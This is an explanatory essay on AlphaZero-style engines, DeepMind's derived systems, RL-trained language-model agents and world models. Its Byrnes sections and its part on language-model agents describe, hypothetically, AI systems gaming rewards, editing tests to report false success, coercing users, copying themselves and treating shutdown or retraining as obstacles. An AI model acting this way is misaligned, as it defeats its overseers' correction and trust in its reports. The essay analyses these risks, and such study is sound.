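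Silver and Sutton (2025) predict in a book chapter that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In a response, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees with this forecast but disagrees with them about whether people could control such agents.

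Silver and Sutton point out that the world is full of measurable quantities that could serve as rewards, such as costs, exam results, energy consumption and heart rates. They suggest that optimizing even one of these well enough might produce broad intelligence, because achieving a simple goal in a complex environment can require many different skills. On this view, AlphaZero would be narrow because chess is a narrow environment. Jebari and Lundborg hold almost the reverse view, that an agent is general because its desires are general.

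To let users steer such an agent, Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that is itself a neural network. If a user asks for help with fitness, the network might compute a reward from heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they are, and a second, slower training process would adjust the reward function to increase that satisfaction.

One of Byrnes's objections is that the agent could increase the measurements without doing what the user wanted, for instance by attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker. At two steps per second, the counter would record 172,800 steps a day while the user sat still. The agent could also force the user to exercise and prevent them from changing its goal.

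Another objection applies even if the reward function is right. A planner usually uses a learned value function to compare plans, and this function only approximates the reward and may be wrong in new situations. People show the same gap when they avoid a drug they would find rewarding, because they don't want to become addicted. Training corrects the value function after the agent carries out a plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward function.

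Developers normally deal with such failures by switching the system off, changing the reward and training again. This can fix mistakes like the one in the racing game *Coast Runners*, where a boat scored points by going round in circles. But a good enough planner would foresee the intervention and treat it as another obstacle. Byrnes therefore expects the usual method to work well for years and then fail suddenly. *Foom & Doom 2*, another of Byrnes's essays, adds that the problem will get worse if developers write reward functions in code instead of giving instructions in ordinary language, as they can with today's language models.

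Byrnes's scenario, like the argument of Cohen and colleagues, requires a planner whose model is accurate for actions it has never tried. MuZero's model is not accurate for such actions. Byrnes's forecast about language models has not come true so far, because they have kept improving quickly through 2026. That doesn't affect the argument about planners, which would apply to any system that planned well enough, including one built from a language model.

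### What DeepMind built from the engines

DeepMind has used AlphaZero and MuZero for several problems outside games. In each case, its researchers first turned the problem into a single-player game.

| Program | Position | Move | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero for video, 2022 | A partly compressed video | How strongly to compress the next frame | Beating its own earlier results | Files 6.28% smaller at the same quality |
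| AlphaTensor, 2022 | An array of numbers that represents a matrix multiplication | One more multiplication step | −1 per step | 47 multiplications instead of 49 for 4 × 4 matrices, in arithmetic with only 0 and 1 |
| AlphaDev, 2023 | An unfinished program | One more processor instruction | Correct output and speed | 42 instructions instead of 46 for sorting five numbers |
| AlphaProof, 2024 | The statements that remain to be proved | One step of a formal proof | −1 per step | Three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad |

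A program that compresses video has to decide how much detail to keep in each frame while staying within a total size. Detail in one frame leaves less room for later ones, so the program has to plan across the whole video. Some videos are much harder to compress than others, which makes a fixed scoring scale misleading. DeepMind's researchers therefore had MuZero compete with its own past results on the same video, with a reward of 1 if it did better and −1 otherwise. MuZero saved 6.28% in tests against the standard method for a widely used video format, and an average of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic.

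A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the usual way of multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way that takes 7. His method also works on two 4 × 4 matrices if you divide each into four 2 × 2 blocks. Applying it once to the blocks and again to multiply each pair of blocks takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

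AlphaTensor looks for shorter methods. It represents the problem as an array T of 16 × 16 × 16 numbers. A move chooses three lists of 16 numbers, u, v and w, and changes every entry of the array:

Tᵢⱼₖ → Tᵢⱼₖ − uᵢ · vⱼ · wₖ

If every entry is zero after R moves, those moves describe a correct method with R multiplications. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor chooses each of the 48 numbers in a move from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. That gives 5⁴⁸ (about 4 × 10³³) possible moves, so it searches only a sample of them, as Sampled MuZero does. The method with 47 multiplications works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, but AlphaTensor also found improvements for ordinary numbers. Its method for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 one uses 76 multiplications, compared with 80 for the best earlier method.

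AlphaDev builds a short sorting program by adding one processor instruction at a time. DeepMind's code runs the program on test inputs and rewards AlphaDev for correct, fast sorting. Programmers added the resulting routines to a standard library for the language C++. According to DeepMind, the new routines were up to 70% faster for very short lists, but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items.

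AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check every step. It combines a language model, which proposes steps, with AlphaZero's search and training methods. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean for it. AlphaProof took up to three days on a single problem, while contestants had four and a half hours for each set of three. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point below a gold medal.

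AlphaProof also kept learning during the contest, by generating variations of each problem and training on them. It therefore lacked one of the six limits on ordinary engines, which is that they don't learn while in use. Nothing dangerous followed, which is unsurprising, because its moves were still only steps in a proof and Lean still checked whether they were valid.

The search and the training loop carried over from one program to the next, but each time DeepMind's researchers had to choose a new way to represent positions, a new set of moves and a new reward, then train new networks. Jebari and Lundborg had likewise written that a program punished for losing at chess would need reprogramming before it could learn Tetris.

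Only the video program used a learned model in its search. The other three could use exact rules, since subtraction, processor instructions and proof steps all have definite results. Much of the later success came from problems whose rules people could write down exactly, although MuZero's learned model was meant to extend search to problems without known rules.

### How language models became general agents

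Like AlphaProof, the most general agents as of late 2026 are built on language models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning and connect them to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Before receiving any reward, the models learn to predict an enormous amount of human text, which gives them some knowledge of almost every subject, an advantage that AlphaZero and MuZero lacked.

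Reinforcement learning then works much as it does in the engines. The model attempts a task whose result a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear example in 2025 with the training method for its model R1. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer receives a reward r, which is mainly 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to

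A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the two correct answers more likely. In a version trained without human examples of reasoning, this training raised the share of correct answers on a hard mathematics competition for American schools from about 16% to more than 70%.

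The check plays the same role as the final result in AlphaZero's games. In both cases, people write code that recognizes success, and the program finds its own way to achieve it.

Some language models also search when they answer. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning, trying an approach and going back when it finds a mistake. Nobody programmed these steps, just as nobody programmed the look-ahead inside Leela's network, but here a reader can see at least part of them. Other systems generate many answers and choose the most common one, or use a separate program to pick the best.

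A full tree search over text is harder. DeepSeek's researchers, inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, tried MCTS and reported that it didn't work well. A chess position has about 32 legal moves, but a language model chooses each word or piece of a word from more than 100,000 possibilities. Two steps of text therefore give over ten billion branches, compared with about a thousand for two plies of chess. The researchers also found it difficult to train a value network to judge whether half-finished reasoning was on the right track.

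Board games avoid both problems. In 2024 a DeepMind team led by John Schultz trained a language model on chess and other board games written out as text, then used it to guide MCTS. During the search the model predicted the next position itself, as MuZero does, instead of calling a game engine, but it wrote the position as readable text. It reached grandmaster level in chess with a search much closer in size to a human's than to an ordinary engine's. Training the model to write out a small search tree as part of its answer also improved its play.

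Language models can also be used on problems that once needed their own engine. In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models repeatedly rewrite programs, and other code scores the results. In 2025 it found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. AlphaTensor's method used 47, but it worked only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1. DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve on many other problems, from scheduling work in data centres to designing circuits. People still had to write the code that scored each solution, but they didn't have to turn each problem into a game with its own board and moves.

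### What the engines had that language models lack

Language-model agents largely lack the engines' fixed set of moves and closed model. AlphaDev and a language model that writes software can have almost the same reward, since both may be scored by running tests on their programs. But AlphaDev can only add instructions to the program it is writing, while a language model with access to the whole project may also be able to edit the tests. Byrnes describes an experimental setup in which a program could get a high score by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. AlphaDev couldn't have done this, even if doing so would have raised its reward, because no sequence of its moves changes the test code.

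AlphaDev's search uses only the exact effects of processor instructions. A language model is trained on text about test files, operating systems and the habits of programmers, and it can use any of this to choose its actions. Developers can restrict the commands available to it for a particular job, but they can't easily restrict what it learned in training.

General agents need an interface that is open to many kinds of task. A text box and a command line serve for thousands of them, so users don't have to design a new interface for each one. Much of the work that DeepMind's researchers did for AlphaTensor or AlphaDev now happens before release, when companies build large collections of training tasks and write the code that checks the results. Once a model has trained on enough of these tasks, a user can give it an unfamiliar one in a sentence. Mistakes in the reward also matter more when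 a model can be used so widely. A flaw in AlphaTensor's reward would have produced bad multiplication methods, whereas a language model can carry a habit learned from a flawed check into a different job.

Byrnes thinks today's language models are fairly safe because they are trained on human text. A model that learns to predict what people write also tends to act like them, including their kindness and respect for rules. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this effect, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward. Byrnes wrote in April 2025 that the models got most of their ability from text and a small but growing part from reinforcement learning, and that bad behaviour was growing with that part. If this is right, language models become more like the engines as developers rely more on checkable rewards, but without the engines' limits on what they can do and know.

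### Agents with learned world models in 2026

Other researchers still work on planners closer to MuZero, especially for robots and self-driving cars. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit and implicit world models, two ways for a system to represent how the world works. An *explicit* model predicts what follows from an action, so a program can run it forward to compare plans, as MuZero does. In an *implicit* model, the same kind of knowledge is spread through a large network, with no separate part that a program can run forward. Language models mostly have implicit world models.

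Oh argues that an agent with a world model might not have to start again for each task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a new task requires a new reward and possibly new states and actions, and the agent has to learn its behaviour from scratch. If the agent has a separate model of its surroundings, people can change the goal and keep the model. A robot that has learned how objects move when pushed could use that to clear a table or to set one.

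MuZero gains little from this because its model only has to keep the information its own rewards require. The model might lack what it would need, for example, to capture as many stones as possible in a corner of a Go board that could no longer affect the result. The Dreamer programs, which began at Google, learn to reconstruct what they observe and should therefore keep more information that is useful for other tasks. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, although it trained a new network for each. In 2025 its successor, Dreamer 4, learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings and practised inside that model. It then found diamonds in the real game, which it had not played during training.

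These programs are broader than the board-game engines, but people still choose their goals. Oh lists long-term planning and *autonomous goal formation*, in which a system sets its own goals, among the main unsolved problems. Autonomous goal formation is close to what Jebari and Lundborg said an engine could never do unaided. Language-model agents have become useful without it because users state a goal in words and the models have enough knowledge of people and the world to work out many of the smaller goals that follow.
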